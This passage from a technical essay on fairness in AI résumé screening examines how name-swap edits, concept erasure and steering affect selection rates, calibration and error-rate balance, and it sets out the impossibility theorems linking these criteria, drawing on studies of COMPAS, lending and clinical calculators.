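The swapped-name edit raised the ratio in the pool because the unedited model favored group A, which already had the higher interview rate. Many recent models favor Black and female candidates instead. Suppose the unedited model had added 0.05 for a B name and subtracted 0.05 for an A name. It would have interviewed 50% of group A and 40% of group B, a ratio of 0.80, which just meets the four-fifths rule. Removing the name effect would eliminate the 10-point swap gap, but the interview rates would again be 55% and 35%, and the employer would fail the rule with a ratio of 0.64.

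Whether this happens depends on the pool as well as the model. In the study by Gaebler and colleagues, 45% of the 801 applicants for teaching jobs were Black and 39% were White, and 67% of all applicants were women. GPT-3.5 rated each application from 1 to 5, and the researchers computed adverse-impact ratios for three possible cut-offs.

- If the school district advanced only applicants rated 5, the model would select women more often than men, and Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones.
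- With a cut-off of 4, it would select White applicants more often, and men and women at nearly the same rate.
- With a cut-off of 3, the rates would be nearly equal for both race and gender.

The estimates were imprecise, so the reversal between 5 and 4 may be partly noise. When the researchers put different names on the same applications, the eight models they tested generally rated women moderately above men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately above White ones. At a cut-off of 4, then, the name effect was opposite to the racial disparity in selection rates. Removing it could have widened the disparity, though probably not by much, since deleting names and pronouns hardly changed the ratios. GPT-3.5 is also long out of date, so these results are better evidence that the two measures can diverge than of how a current screener behaves.

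A disparity can also disadvantage White or male applicants. In *The Extension of Disparate Impact Theory to White Men*, Didech asks whether a White man could sue over a neutral hiring policy that disadvantages his group. Burrows writes that the disparate-impact provisions protect qualified workers of all backgrounds. On that view, an employer would have to check the ratio in both directions after an edit.

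### Averages and cut-offs

The rates in the table assume that the employer draws interviewees at random according to their scores. If it instead interviews everyone who scores above 0.50, neither the swapped-name edit nor full erasure changes any decisions. All four models choose the 700 applicants from group A and the 300 from group B who have an unbroken history, so the ratio is 0.43 for each model.

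Other cut-offs produce different disparities. After full erasure, a cut-off of 0.70 selects 300 applicants from group B and none from group A. A cut-off of 0.25 selects everyone in group B and 70% of group A. Linear erasure equalizes average scores, but a selection rate depends on how many people fall on each side of the cut-off. An employer that uses a cut-off has to measure the ratio at that cut-off.

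Nonlinear erasure could in principle solve this problem. If the edited activations are statistically independent of the group, any decision based on them alone has the same selection rate in both groups, at every cut-off. Simai and colleagues tested their autoencoder on a task where a classifier labeled tweets as happy or sad, with race inferred from dialect. When the rates at which the classifier applied each label differed by about 3 percentage points between the groups, its accuracy was about 69%. An earlier nonlinear method reached about 60% at the same difference, or 67% when its training also used the sentiment labels. Always guessing the more common label would have given an accuracy of about 55%.

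Simai and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover the pool, because work history isn't independent of the group. They simulated this problem with three content variables, two independent of the trait and one linked to it. After erasure, the trait stayed unpredictable and the two independent variables survived almost intact. The third became gradually harder to recover as they strengthened its link to the trait. By analogy, a résumé screener would lose more information about a qualification the more closely that qualification tracked group membership.

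Independence also doesn't constrain which members of a group the model selects. An autoencoder could give the code 1 to A applicants with an unbroken history and B applicants with a broken one, and 0 to everyone else. If 70% of each group have the code 1, the code reveals nothing about the group. The code and the group together determine the history, so the reconstruction is perfect. An employer that interviewed everyone with the code 1 would achieve demographic parity, but in group B it would interview all the applicants with a broken history and none of the others. Training on real text might never produce such a code, but the two conditions in the guarantee don't exclude it. Simai and colleagues warn that concept erasure is "not a fairness guarantee".

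### Counterfactual methods and group rates

Counterfactual fairness, as Kusner and colleagues define it, is more closely connected to selection rates than a name swap is, because it lets everything that depends on the group change along with it. In the pool, the hidden number that stands for an applicant's luck, health and other background factors has the same distribution in both groups. A prediction that depends only on that number must also have the same distribution in both groups, so counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity here. This requires the group to be independent of the background factors, which may not be true for real applicants.

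Selection rates can be equal even when group membership changes individual results. For example, an employer could interview the 45% of group A with the best hidden numbers and a random 45% of group B. Many individuals would then have had a different result as members of the other group.

Song and colleagues cite work by Rosenblatt and Witter that treats the two conditions as equivalent in traditional classification, but note that swap tests on language models can't rely on this equivalence because they leave out the background factors.

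Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, provide a direct test of what removing the effect of a trait does to group rates. Their method runs a model twice for each person, once with each value of the protected trait, and averages the two predictions:

f̂(x) = ½ [f(x, 0) + f(x, 1)]

In the pool, averaging each résumé's scores under both names gives (0.75 + 0.65)/2 = 0.70 with an unbroken history and (0.25 + 0.15)/2 = 0.20 without one. A perfect swapped-name edit gives the same scores, so a developer could get the same result from a closed model by submitting each résumé under both names.

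Arévalo and Oliva prove that averaging achieves demographic parity if the other features are independent of the trait. They call this assumption mild but acknowledge that it fails in all three of their datasets, and real groups rarely satisfy it. They applied the method to three kinds of conventional prediction model. The table gives the difference in positive prediction rates between groups, in percentage points, before and after averaging.

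| Prediction (protected trait) | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000, Adult census data (sex) | 18.7 → 11.6 | 19.3 → 18.4 | 18.5 → 16.5 |
| Reoffending, COMPAS (race) | 23.6 → 16.3 | 18.3 → 13.4 | 18.2 → 14.1 |
| Credit risk, German Credit (age) | 10.7 → 5.1 | 6.0 → 4.3 | 7.0 → 4.1 |

The difference shrank in all nine cases but never disappeared, and accuracy changed by less than a point. On the income data, the difference barely changed for the random forest, perhaps because the model could learn much the same thing from marital status and other features that correlate with sex. Arévalo and Oliva also tested a method that directly targets group outcomes by changing predictions near the cut-off in favor of the disadvantaged group. With logistic regression, this reduced the difference on the income data to 4.6 points, but accuracy fell from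 84.6% to 78.4%.

### Prompts and corrections that target group rates

Prompts can also change selection rates. Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues, in *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning*, converted records from four datasets into text and asked language models for predictions about income, credit risk and health coverage. They measured the ratio between men's and women's positive prediction rates, which is calculated the same way as the adverse-impact ratio.

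They first wrote instructions by hand, telling the model, for example, to ignore sex, to give positive answers to men and women at the same rate, or to favor women slightly. None worked reliably across models. They then had a language model rewrite the instruction 100 times, using the resulting rates as feedback. On the Adult income data, the best instruction raised Llama 3 8B's ratio from 0.78 to 0.94 with no loss of accuracy, and Mixtral's from 0.51 to 0.95 with a loss of 1 point. Mistral 7B improved only from 0.36 to 0.55. These results may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose among instructions partly by their ratios on the test data.

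Another method gave the model solved examples of people of the same sex as the person being judged, and a larger share of the examples for women had positive answers. With enough positive examples, the model selected women more often than men. The researchers also had larger models review their own answers in batches of 40 and change some if selection rates differed by more than 15 points. This review raised Claude's ratio on the income data from 0.50 to 0.98 but lowered its accuracy from 79% to 73%. On the health coverage data, it lowered the ratio from 0.77 to 0.72.

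Except for the instruction to ignore sex, these methods reach equal rates by taking sex into account. When a model changes an answer to balance a batch, a person's result depends on their sex and on who else is in the batch. Cherepanova and colleagues acknowledge that similar people may not get similar predictions. In hiring, a swap test could detect this only if it ran on whole batches rather than on one résumé at a time.

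Removing the protected trait from the input doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. In *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025) developed a method for closed models that doesn't need to know a person's group when making a decision. They deleted race and sex from the census and criminal records, asked the language model to estimate each person's outcome and group, and trained a small classifier on these estimates to make accurate predictions at similar rates across groups.

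When the researchers left out the estimates of group membership, the trade-off between accuracy and fairness usually got worse. The exceptions were the COMPAS data, where the model guessed race too poorly for the guesses to help, and a set of short biographies, where its predictions of people's occupations already revealed their sex. In most cases, the method worked better because it inferred the trait the researchers had deleted. An employer that used it could truthfully say that race and sex were not in the input, but its decisions might still depend on the model's guess about each applicant's race or sex.

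Xian and colleagues also say it is unclear whether reducing social bias in a language model improves group fairness, because group fairness depends on the task's data. A developer who has steered a model away from stereotypes, or removed its reaction to names, would still have to count how many people the model selects from each group in the employer's own pool.

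## Calibration and error rates after an edit

Selection rates measure the share of each group that an employer interviews, but not whether it interviews the applicants who could do the job. Calibration and error-rate balance compare a model's scores and decisions with whether applicants could do the job. An edit to the model can improve calibration and worsen error-rate balance, or the reverse.

### What the two conditions protect

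Let S be an applicant's score and G the applicant's group, and let Y be 1 if the applicant suits the job and 0 if not. A score is calibrated within groups if

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s

for every group g and every score s that the model gives to someone in that group. Error-rate balance has two parts:

P(interview | Y = 1, G = A) = P(interview | Y = 1, G = B)

P(interview | Y = 0, G = A) = P(interview | Y = 0, G = B)

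The first line equalizes true-positive rates, the share of suitable applicants who get an interview. Computer scientists call this condition alone "equal opportunity". The second line equalizes false-positive rates, the share of unsuitable applicants who get an interview.

Calibration lets the person using a score interpret it the same way for every group. If a score of 0.70 meant an 80% chance of suitability in one group and 60% in the other, a recruiter who used the same cutoff for both would unknowingly hold them to different standards. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the usual moral argument, that decisions based on such a score are systematically less justified for one group. Error-rate balance instead protects applicants, by giving suitable people the same risk of wrongful rejection in each group and unsuitable people the same chance of a mistaken interview.

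Whether calibration or a particular error rate matters more depends on the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that missed cases may matter most for a screening test that only triggers a second look. When a judge decides whether to detain someone, a false positive means jailing a person who would have committed no crime, so equal false-positive rates matter more. A physician who applies one threshold to a clinical score needs the score to be calibrated. A résumé screener is most like the screening test, because an interview is a second look and a rejected applicant doesn't get one.

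Checking either condition requires data on true outcomes, which a swapped-name test never uses. An employer learns how the people it hired performed, but not how the people it turned away would have performed. Recorded outcomes may also be biased. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) note in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that Black and White people who commit the same offense are often arrested at different rates, so a model that predicts arrests can overstate Black defendants' risk of offending. Supervisors' performance ratings could mislead an employer in the same way.

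Calibration is a weak guarantee even when the records are perfect. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores applicants only by neighborhood, ignoring their income and credit history. If both races default at similar rates within each neighborhood, the scores are calibrated, yet the bank can use them to refuse creditworthy minority applicants who live in high-risk areas. In the example pool, a model could give every A applicant 0.55 and every B applicant 0.35. These scores equal the base rates, so they are perfectly calibrated within each group, even though they depend only on group membership.

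### Calibration when the name only added bias

In the pool described so far, the unedited model is not calibrated, because it gives an A applicant 0.75 and a B applicant 0.65 when each has a 70% chance of being suitable. The swapped-name edit corrects this by giving both applicants 0.70. Fully erasing linear group information makes the model miscalibrated again, because the A applicant then gets 0.60 and the B applicant 0.80.

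The error rates follow from the same scores. Under the swapped-name edit, for example, 490 of group A's 550 suitable applicants score 0.70 and the other 60 score 0.20. The employer interviews 343 + 12 = 355 of the 550, or 64.5%.

| | Unedited | Swapped-name edit | Full linear erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores that stand for 70% (A, B) | 0.75, 0.65 | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.60, 0.80 |
| Scores that stand for 20% (A, B) | 0.25, 0.15 | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.10, 0.30 |
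| Calibrated within groups | No | Yes | No |
| True-positive rate (A, B) | 69.5%, 45.0% | 64.5%, 50.0% | 54.5%, 60.0% |
| False-positive rate (A, B) | 48.3%, 21.9% | 43.3%, 26.9% | 33.3%, 36.9% |

The swapped-name edit narrows the gap in true-positive rates from 24.5 points to 14.5. The rest of the gap remains because 40% of group B's suitable applicants have a broken work history, compared with 11% of group A's, and the model can't distinguish suitable applicants with a broken history from unsuitable ones. Full erasure comes closer to error-rate balance, with a gap of 5.5 points in favor of B, but it scores a B applicant at 0.80 and an equally promising A applicant at 0.60, so a recruiter who read the scores would prefer the B applicant. This conflict between calibration and error-rate balance is general when base rates differ, as the next section explains.

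Unequal error rates don't depend on the assumption that the employer draws interviewees at random. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives an example of a calibrated score for two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. With a cut-off of 0.50 for both groups, the false-positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%, and the false-negative rates (the share of true cases missed) are 28.2% and 52.6%. Lowering the second group's cut-off to 0.30 brings its false-positive rate to 26.9% and its false-negative rate to 26.6%, close to the first group's rates, but people with the same score can then get different decisions depending on their group.

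An employer could recalibrate the erased model's scores by refitting them to labeled outcomes. Xian and colleagues advise doing this with a language model's raw predictions before using them, because they may suit a task poorly and change with the wording of the prompt. In the pool, refitting would turn both 0.60 and 0.80 into 0.70, and both 0.10 and 0.30 into 0.20. These are the same scores that the swapped-name edit produces, so the 20-point gap in interview rates would return.

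### Calibration when a feature means different things

Now suppose that career gaps in group B more often come from caring for relatives and are less informative about a person's work. Of the B applicants with career gaps, 30% suit the job instead of 20%, which raises the group's base rate from 35% to 42%. Everything else stays the same.

A model that sees names could be calibrated in this pool by giving applicants with a broken history 0.20 in group A and 0.30 in group B. A paired audit would find a swap gap of 10 points in favor of B names on those résumés, and the employer might remove it. The best score for a broken history that ignores the group is the average over everyone who has one:

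(300 × 0.20 + 700 × 0.30) / 1,000 = 0.27

This is 7 points too high for applicants from group A and 3 points too low for applicants from group B. The employer would interview 21 more people from group A and 21 fewer from group B, so removing the "bias" would hurt the group with the lower interview rate.

An edit to the activations probably wouldn't produce even a score of 0.27. Moving the name's component to the midpoint would give a score of about 0.25, halfway between the two names' scores. That weights the two groups equally, although 70% of the people with a broken history belong to group B. To get from 0.25 to 0.27, the employer would have to refit the scores to outcomes.

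Removing a trait therefore helps calibration when the trait only added bias, and harms it when the trait helped the model interpret another feature. A paired audit can't distinguish these cases because it finds the same 10-point gap in both pools when names are swapped on résumés with a broken history. The gap is entirely error in the first pool but reflects accurate information in the second. Even in the second pool, accuracy would not be a defense under Title VII for scoring people by name.

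### Sex in recidivism scores and loan models

Recidivism scores estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. According to Corbett-Davies and Goel, men are usually more likely to commit a future violent crime than women with comparable records. A score that ignores sex can therefore overestimate women's risk and lead judges to treat them too harshly.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis argued before the Wisconsin Supreme Court that the use of COMPAS, a commercial risk tool whose score took sex into account, violated his right not to be sentenced on the basis of gender. COMPAS's method is a trade secret, so the two sides disagreed about how it used sex. Loomis argued that it treated sex as a cause of crime. The state replied that COMPAS assessed men and women the same way, then compared each offender with others of the same sex.

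The court ruled against Loomis on either account. It reasoned that any tool that doesn't distinguish men from women will misclassify both, so including sex served accuracy. It also found he had not shown that the sentencing judge relied on sex. The decision gives limited support to sex-specific scores elsewhere, because Loomis did not bring an equal protection claim, the usual constitutional basis for challenging sex classifications. The court also barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long.

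Evidence on how well COMPAS works for women is mixed. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) reports that the tool is calibrated across sex and ethnicity, but also cites a finding that it "systematically overclassif[ies] women in high risk groupings". Both findings can be true if the second is about false-positive rates. If it means that women labeled high-risk reoffend less often than men with the same label, the findings conflict, unless they come from different populations. The *Loomis* court noted that nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin.

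In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) studied about 80,000 personal loans from an American online platform whose model does not use race or sex. The platform withheld its risk score, so they trained a substitute on the same features. The substitute was well calibrated for White, Asian and Hispanic borrowers, but it underestimated Black borrowers' risk of default and slightly overestimated women's. When they added estimates of each borrower's race and sex, based largely on names, predicted and actual default rates matched in every group.

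The platform's profits fit this explanation. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for the other racial groups, and loans to men returned 8.3%, compared with 9.1% for women. American lending law would forbid the better-calibrated model, which uses race and sex. Coots and colleagues estimate that it would lower the approval rate for Black applicants by 3 percentage points and raise the rate for women by 1.5 points, so ignoring both traits had favored Black applicants and disadvantaged women.

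Overall accuracy barely changed. The model ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter 66.5% of the time without race and sex and 66.7% of the time with them. A developer who checked only overall accuracy after an edit could miss this kind of calibration loss.

### Race in clinical calculators

Doctors have dropped race from some medical calculators with little loss of accuracy. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* describes one that estimates a woman's chance of a successful vaginal birth after a cesarean. The 2007 version gave Black and Hispanic women a 15% to 18% lower chance than White women. Later studies in the United States, Canada and Sweden found no evidence that race meaningfully improved its predictions. A 2021 version replaced race with clinical factors such as chronic hypertension and performed equally well. PREVENT, a heart-risk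 model from the American Heart Association, uses biomarkers, medication history and measures of social deprivation instead of race, and predicts about as well as the earlier model.

*Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* describes a case closer to the second pool. Black participants' family history of disease was underreported, so a record with no family history was weaker evidence of low risk for them than for White participants. A score without race underpredicted Black participants' risk, and adding race improved calibration. It also raised the Black share of the half with higher predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%. If doctors used such a score to decide whom to screen, leaving race out would reduce Black patients' access to screening.

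The remedy for the first two calculators was to measure what race had stood in for. An employer hiring from the second pool could similarly ask applicants why they had a career gap. If the reason explained the difference in suitability, the model could be calibrated in both groups without using names.

Adding a trait can also do harm without improving calibration. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* compares models with and without race for emergency department patients. With race added, the model identified 43.2% of admitted Black patients, down from 53.5%, and 65.4% of admitted White patients, up from 64.7%. The gap roughly doubled, although overall accuracy stayed at 76.75% and calibration was generally good with or without race. Hospital staff decide whom to admit, so a model could predict admissions well and still reproduce any bias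 in past decisions.

### Error rates measured after steering

Most measurements of error rates after an edit come from Bias in Bios, the set of short biographies on which Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE. For each of the 28 professions, researchers compute the difference between a profession classifier's true-positive rates for men and women. They then summarize the 28 differences by taking their root mean square.

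In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) steered the activations of men's biographies toward those of women's in two ways. Mean matching adds the difference between the two group averages. The second method also matches the groups' covariances, which describe how the activations spread around the average. They then trained a new profession classifier on the steered activations.

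For Llama-2-7B, the typical gap was 14.3 points without steering, 13.9 with means matched, and 8.5 with both means and covariances matched. Matching both lowered accuracy only from 78.6% to 78.3%. Matching means alone also did little for BERT but reduced GPT-2's gap from 16.8 points to 9.4. As in the LEACE experiments, equalizing mean activations did not reliably equalize error rates.

Simai and colleagues repeated the comparison, but they trained the profession classifier on the original activations and did not retrain it after steering. They also steered in the opposite direction, from women to men. The table gives both teams' results for BERT.

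| Steering method (BERT) | Typical gap, retrained classifier | Accuracy | Typical gap, fixed classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 points | 79.9% | Not reported | 80.5% |
| Averages matched | 14.1 points | 79.7% | 10.9 points | 78.2% |
| Averages and covariances matched | 9.3 points | 78.5% | 15.4 points | 74.0% |

The method that did better with a retrained classifier did worse with a fixed one. This reversal also appeared in Llama models, though the two teams used different versions. Matching covariances changes the activations more, which may explain why a classifier trained on the original activations works less well afterward. The test with a fixed classifier is closer to the employer's situation, because a developer who edits a screener normally leaves the later layers unchanged. But without the unsteered model's gap for comparison, it is unclear whether either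 method narrowed the gap in that test.

Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) target error rates directly in *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*. They look for the smallest change to the distribution of activations after which the most accurate classifier would have equal true-positive rates across groups, however different mistakes are weighted. On the Llama-2-7B biographies, steering toward that distribution reduced the gap for every profession. It often matched or beat the method of Singh and colleagues, and accuracy was between 77% and 79% for all methods.

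Sharma and colleagues' guarantee assumes that activations are normally distributed (bell-shaped) and that base rates are equal across groups. The example pool violates the second assumption. Sharma and colleagues note that reweighting the data can equalize the base rates first, but this changes only the data used to compute the edit. The employer's applicants would still have base rates of 55% and 35%.

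A second experiment by Singh and colleagues suggests how much a difference in base rates can affect accuracy after steering. They predicted whether tweets were positive or negative, and varied the share of positive tweets in African American English. When the dialect was equally common among positive and negative tweets, steering lowered accuracy only from 75.9% to 75.1%. When 95% of the positive tweets were in that dialect, accuracy after steering was 63.5%. Steering had removed the link between dialect and the true-positive gap, but in this case dialect was also strong evidence of the right answer.

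### Language models as risk scorers

Before an edit, many language models' scores are poorly calibrated even across the whole population. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, gave 17 models descriptions of people from American census data and had them predict whether each person earned more than $50,000. They used each model's probability for the answer as its score and compared it with people's actual incomes. Models trained to follow instructions were generally overconfident, often giving scores near 0 or 1.

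The form of the question greatly affected calibration. GPT-4o mini's scores differed from actual rates by an average of 0.24 with multiple-choice answers, but by only 0.05 when the prompt requested a numerical probability. An employer that uses the probability of a "yes" as its score, as in the example pool, should therefore check whether asking directly for a number gives better-calibrated scores.

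The researchers also compared racial groups. The two worst models, Mixtral 8x22B and Yi 34B, scored Black people on average 0.17 and 0.13 lower than Asian people with the same true probability of a high income. The other models showed no differences this large, and some without instruction training favored Black people instead. All these models are now old, so the figures are poor evidence about current screeners. The figures also don't show the cause. A model might react to race itself, which an edit could address, or give the wrong weight to features such as occupation, which a swapped-name edit would not change.

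No published study appears to have measured calibration within groups both before and after a steering edit. Singh and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues report true-positive gaps and accuracy, and Anderson and colleagues, in their work on infections and reoffending, report error-rate gaps before steering. A researcher could test calibration on any open model with the census data that Cruz and colleagues used. The researcher would score the same people with and without the edit, sort each group into bands by score, and compare the average score in each band with the share who earn more than $50,000. A good result would apply only to that population and question, so an employer would need to repeat the test with outcomes from its own applicants.

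## Why one edit cannot meet every notion

The swapped-name edit produced calibrated scores for the example pool but left the error rates unequal. Full erasure brought the error rates closer together, but the scores were no longer calibrated. A better edit would not remove this conflict, because it comes from the groups' different base rates.

Researchers proved this after a public dispute over COMPAS, the recidivism tool at issue in *Loomis*. In 2016, ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White ones to get a high-risk label. The tool's maker, Northpointe, answered that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) analyzed the same records from Broward County, Florida, and found that both sides' figures were correct.

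### The theorem on average scores

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that three fairness conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect. The first condition is that scores are calibrated within each group. The second is that people who have the outcome (the positives, here the suitable applicants) have the same average score in each group. The third is that people who don't have the outcome (the negatives) also have the same average score in each group. The last two conditions are error-rate balance applied to scores.

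For a given group, let p be the base rate, x the average score of the positives and y the average score of the negatives.

1. Take everyone in the group who has the same score s. By calibration, a share s of them are positives, so their scores add up to the number of positives among them.
2. Adding over all the scores, the group's total score equals its number of positives. Per person, that is p.
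3. The positives contribute px to this average and the negatives contribute (1 − p)y, so px + (1 − p)y = p.
4. By the other two conditions, x and y are the same in both groups. If the second group has base rate q, then qx + (1 − q)y = q.
5. Subtracting one equation from the other gives (p − q)(x − y) = p − q. If the base rates differ, we can divide by p − q, which leaves x − y = 1.

Scores lie between 0 and 1, so x must be 1 and y must be 0. Prediction is then perfect, because every positive scores 1 and every negative scores 0. If the base rates are equal, step 5 reduces to 0 = 0, and x and y can take other values.

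The pool after the swapped-name edit satisfies the first three steps and fails the fourth.

| After the swapped-name edit | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of all scores | 550 | 350 |
| Suitable applicants | 550 | 350 |
| Average score, suitable applicants | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Average score, unsuitable applicants | 0.43 | 0.27 |

The averages match the true-positive and false-positive rates in the previous section because the employer interviews each applicant with probability equal to their score.

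Kleinberg and colleagues leave open when calibration can coexist with just one of the two balance conditions, but in this pool it can't coexist with either. An uninformative calibrated score would give everyone in group A 0.55, and any information raises the average for suitable applicants above that. In group B, the best calibrated score that work history allows gives suitable applicants an average of only 0.50. Similarly, the average for unsuitable applicants is at least 0.43 in group A and at most 0.35 in group B. The employer would need new information about its applicants to close either gap.

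### Precision and error rates

Chouldechova proves a similar result for yes-or-no decisions, using precision, the share of selected people who are truly positive. In a group of N people with base rate p, a decision rule correctly selects pN(1 − FNR) people and wrongly selects (1 − p)N × FPR, where FNR and FPR are the false-negative and false-positive rates. The ratio of wrong to correct selections is also (1 − precision)/precision. Setting the two expressions for this ratio equal and rearranging gives

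FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and the same false-negative rate but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ.

Calibrated scores don't guarantee equal precision. When the employer draws interviewees at random according to the edited scores, 65% of those it interviews from group A are suitable, compared with 50% from group B. But if it interviews everyone who scores above 0.50, precision is 70% in both groups, and the identity gives

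A: 0.55/0.45 × 0.30/0.70 × 0.891 = 0.467

B: 0.35/0.65 × 0.30/0.70 × 0.600 = 0.138

The employer would interview 47% of the unsuitable applicants from group A and 14% of those from group B. It would turn away 11% of the suitable applicants from group A and 40% of those from group B.

In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended, so the first factor in the identity is 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for White defendants. If precision and the false-negative rate were equal across the groups, the false-positive rate would have to be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants. To equalize the false-positive rates, Northpointe would have had to let precision or the false-negative rate differ between the groups, unless its tool never wrongly labeled anyone high-risk.

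### Equal interview rates

Step 2 of the proof also implies that calibration conflicts with equal interview rates. A group's average calibrated score equals its base rate, so an employer that interviews according to the scores must interview 55% of group A and 35% of group B.

An employer that uses a cut-off can sometimes have calibrated scores and still select the same share of each group. Suppose half of group A scored 0.80 and half 0.30, while half of group B scored 0.60 and half 0.10. These scores could be calibrated, since they average 0.55 and 0.35, and a cut-off of 0.50 selects half of each group. But 80% of those selected from group A would be suitable, compared with 60% from group B.

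Equal averages also conflict with the two balance conditions. If x and y are the same in both groups, the overall average px + (1 − p)y still changes with p unless x equals y. If x equals y, the score doesn't separate suitable applicants from unsuitable ones.

### What the theorems leave open

Few employers would insist on exact equality, so it matters how much a tolerance helps. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if all three conditions hold within a relative error of ε, then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or the positives in each group have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε), where

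f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4)

For an error of 1%, f is about 0.105. The base rates in the pool differ by 0.20, so suitable applicants would need an average score of at least 0.895. For an error of 5%, f is 0.32, and the theorem no longer rules anything out in this pool.

The equation in step 3 shows that if the employer keeps exact calibration and allows a gap of 0.05 between the groups in the averages for both suitable and unsuitable applicants, suitable applicants would still have to average at least 0.89 in group A and 0.84 in group B, far above the actual 0.65 and 0.50. But if the base rates were 55% and 53%, and suitable applicants averaged 0.65 in both groups, the averages for unsuitable applicants would differ by only 0.03.

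This may explain why writers disagree about how much the theorems matter in practice. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, write that real systems cannot meet the conflicting criteria together, "even to an approximation". Hoze, in *The Fairness Impossibility Theorem*, thinks the conflict is weaker in practice than feared, citing a 2023 conference paper on tolerances of 2% to 10%. Either view could be right for a particular pool, depending on its base rates and how well the model predicts.

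When base rates are equal, an employer can meet all three conditions by giving everyone the same score, but a more useful score that meets them may not exist. If people with identical features must get identical scores, determining whether such a score exists is computationally hard (NP-complete).

An employer can also make balanced decisions with calibrated scores without contradicting the theorem on average scores, as *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) points out. In the pool, the employer could leave the scores at 0.70 and 0.20 but use them differently for each group. It could interview 68% of group A applicants with an unbroken history and none of the rest. It could interview 86% of group B applicants with an unbroken history and 23% of the rest. Both groups would then have a true-positive rate of 61% and a false-positive rate of 32%. But two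 applicants with the same score would have different chances of an interview because of their group, so a name swap would change the decision.

Another way to avoid the conflict is to replace calibration with a weaker condition. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose one called Spanning. Every calibrated score satisfies it, and it is compatible with equalized odds even in nontrivial cases.

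None of the theorems requires a model to ignore names. The scoring rule in Kleinberg and colleagues' proof uses only a person's features, and the result holds whether or not those features reveal the group. A model that ignores names can therefore satisfy either calibration or balanced error rates while failing the other. The swapped-name edit gives calibrated scores with unbalanced errors. Suppose the employer instead interviews everyone who passes a skills test, and in each group 80% of suitable applicants and 30% of unsuitable applicants pass. The error rates are balanced, but 77% of those who pass in group A are suitable, compared with 59% in group B. The swap gap is zero in both cases, so the employer can't use it to tell them apart.

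### Calibration as the only requirement

One response to the theorems is that most of the criteria are not requirements of fairness. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, defends this view with a coin example. Each person gets a coin labeled with its chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. This does not seem unfair to anyone because of their room.

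Room A has 12 coins labeled 0.75 and 8 labeled 0.125, while room B has 10 labeled 0.6 and 10 labeled 0.4. If the coins land heads at their labeled rates, each room gets 10 heads from 20 coins, so the base rates are equal. But the false-positive rates are 30% in room A and 40% in room B, the false-negative rates are 10% and 40%, and precision is 75% and 60%. The algorithm violates all eleven statistical criteria that Hedden considers except calibration within groups. Hedden concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness.

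A room has no influence on anyone's coin, whereas belonging to group B may well influence a person's career. Hedden grants that the coin example is unrealistic but replies that one fair algorithm that violates a criterion is enough to show that fairness doesn't require it. The reply is valid for fairness in general, but it leaves open whether some kinds of prediction need further conditions. *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarizes the response that they do.

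The example also gives no positive reason for calibration, which Hedden supports with the usual argument that a score should mean the same thing in every group. Hu (2024) argues against this in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*. People belong to many groups, and a score can be calibrated for some of them and not for others. In Hu's example, a score of 8 out of 10 corresponds to an 80% chance of the outcome among Black people, White people, 20-year-olds and 35-year-olds, but 92.5% among men and 67.5% among women. For Emily, a 20-year-old White woman, the score could mean 80% based on her race or age, 67.5% based on her sex, or 70% based on all three. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Calibration by race does not solve it, and only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every possible group.

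Hu's argument undermines the claim that a calibrated score means the same thing for each individual. It doesn't support error-rate balance, which Hu says faces the same problem. An employer might still want calibration by race and sex to check for one known kind of error, a more modest reason than Hedden's. Even that reason is disputed. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement*, describe one case in which miscalibration between groups is unfair and another in which it isn't. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that in ordinary hiring we don't think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias.

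Calibration can also require using group membership. Hedden imagines unlabeled coins, with everyone in room A holding a coin that has a 10% chance of heads and everyone in room B holding one that has a 30% chance. Only an algorithm that uses the room can be calibrated. If blindness and calibration can't both be requirements, Hedden is inclined to drop blindness. That view would count against the swapped-name edit in the pool where career gaps mean different things in the two groups.

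### The ratio of errors

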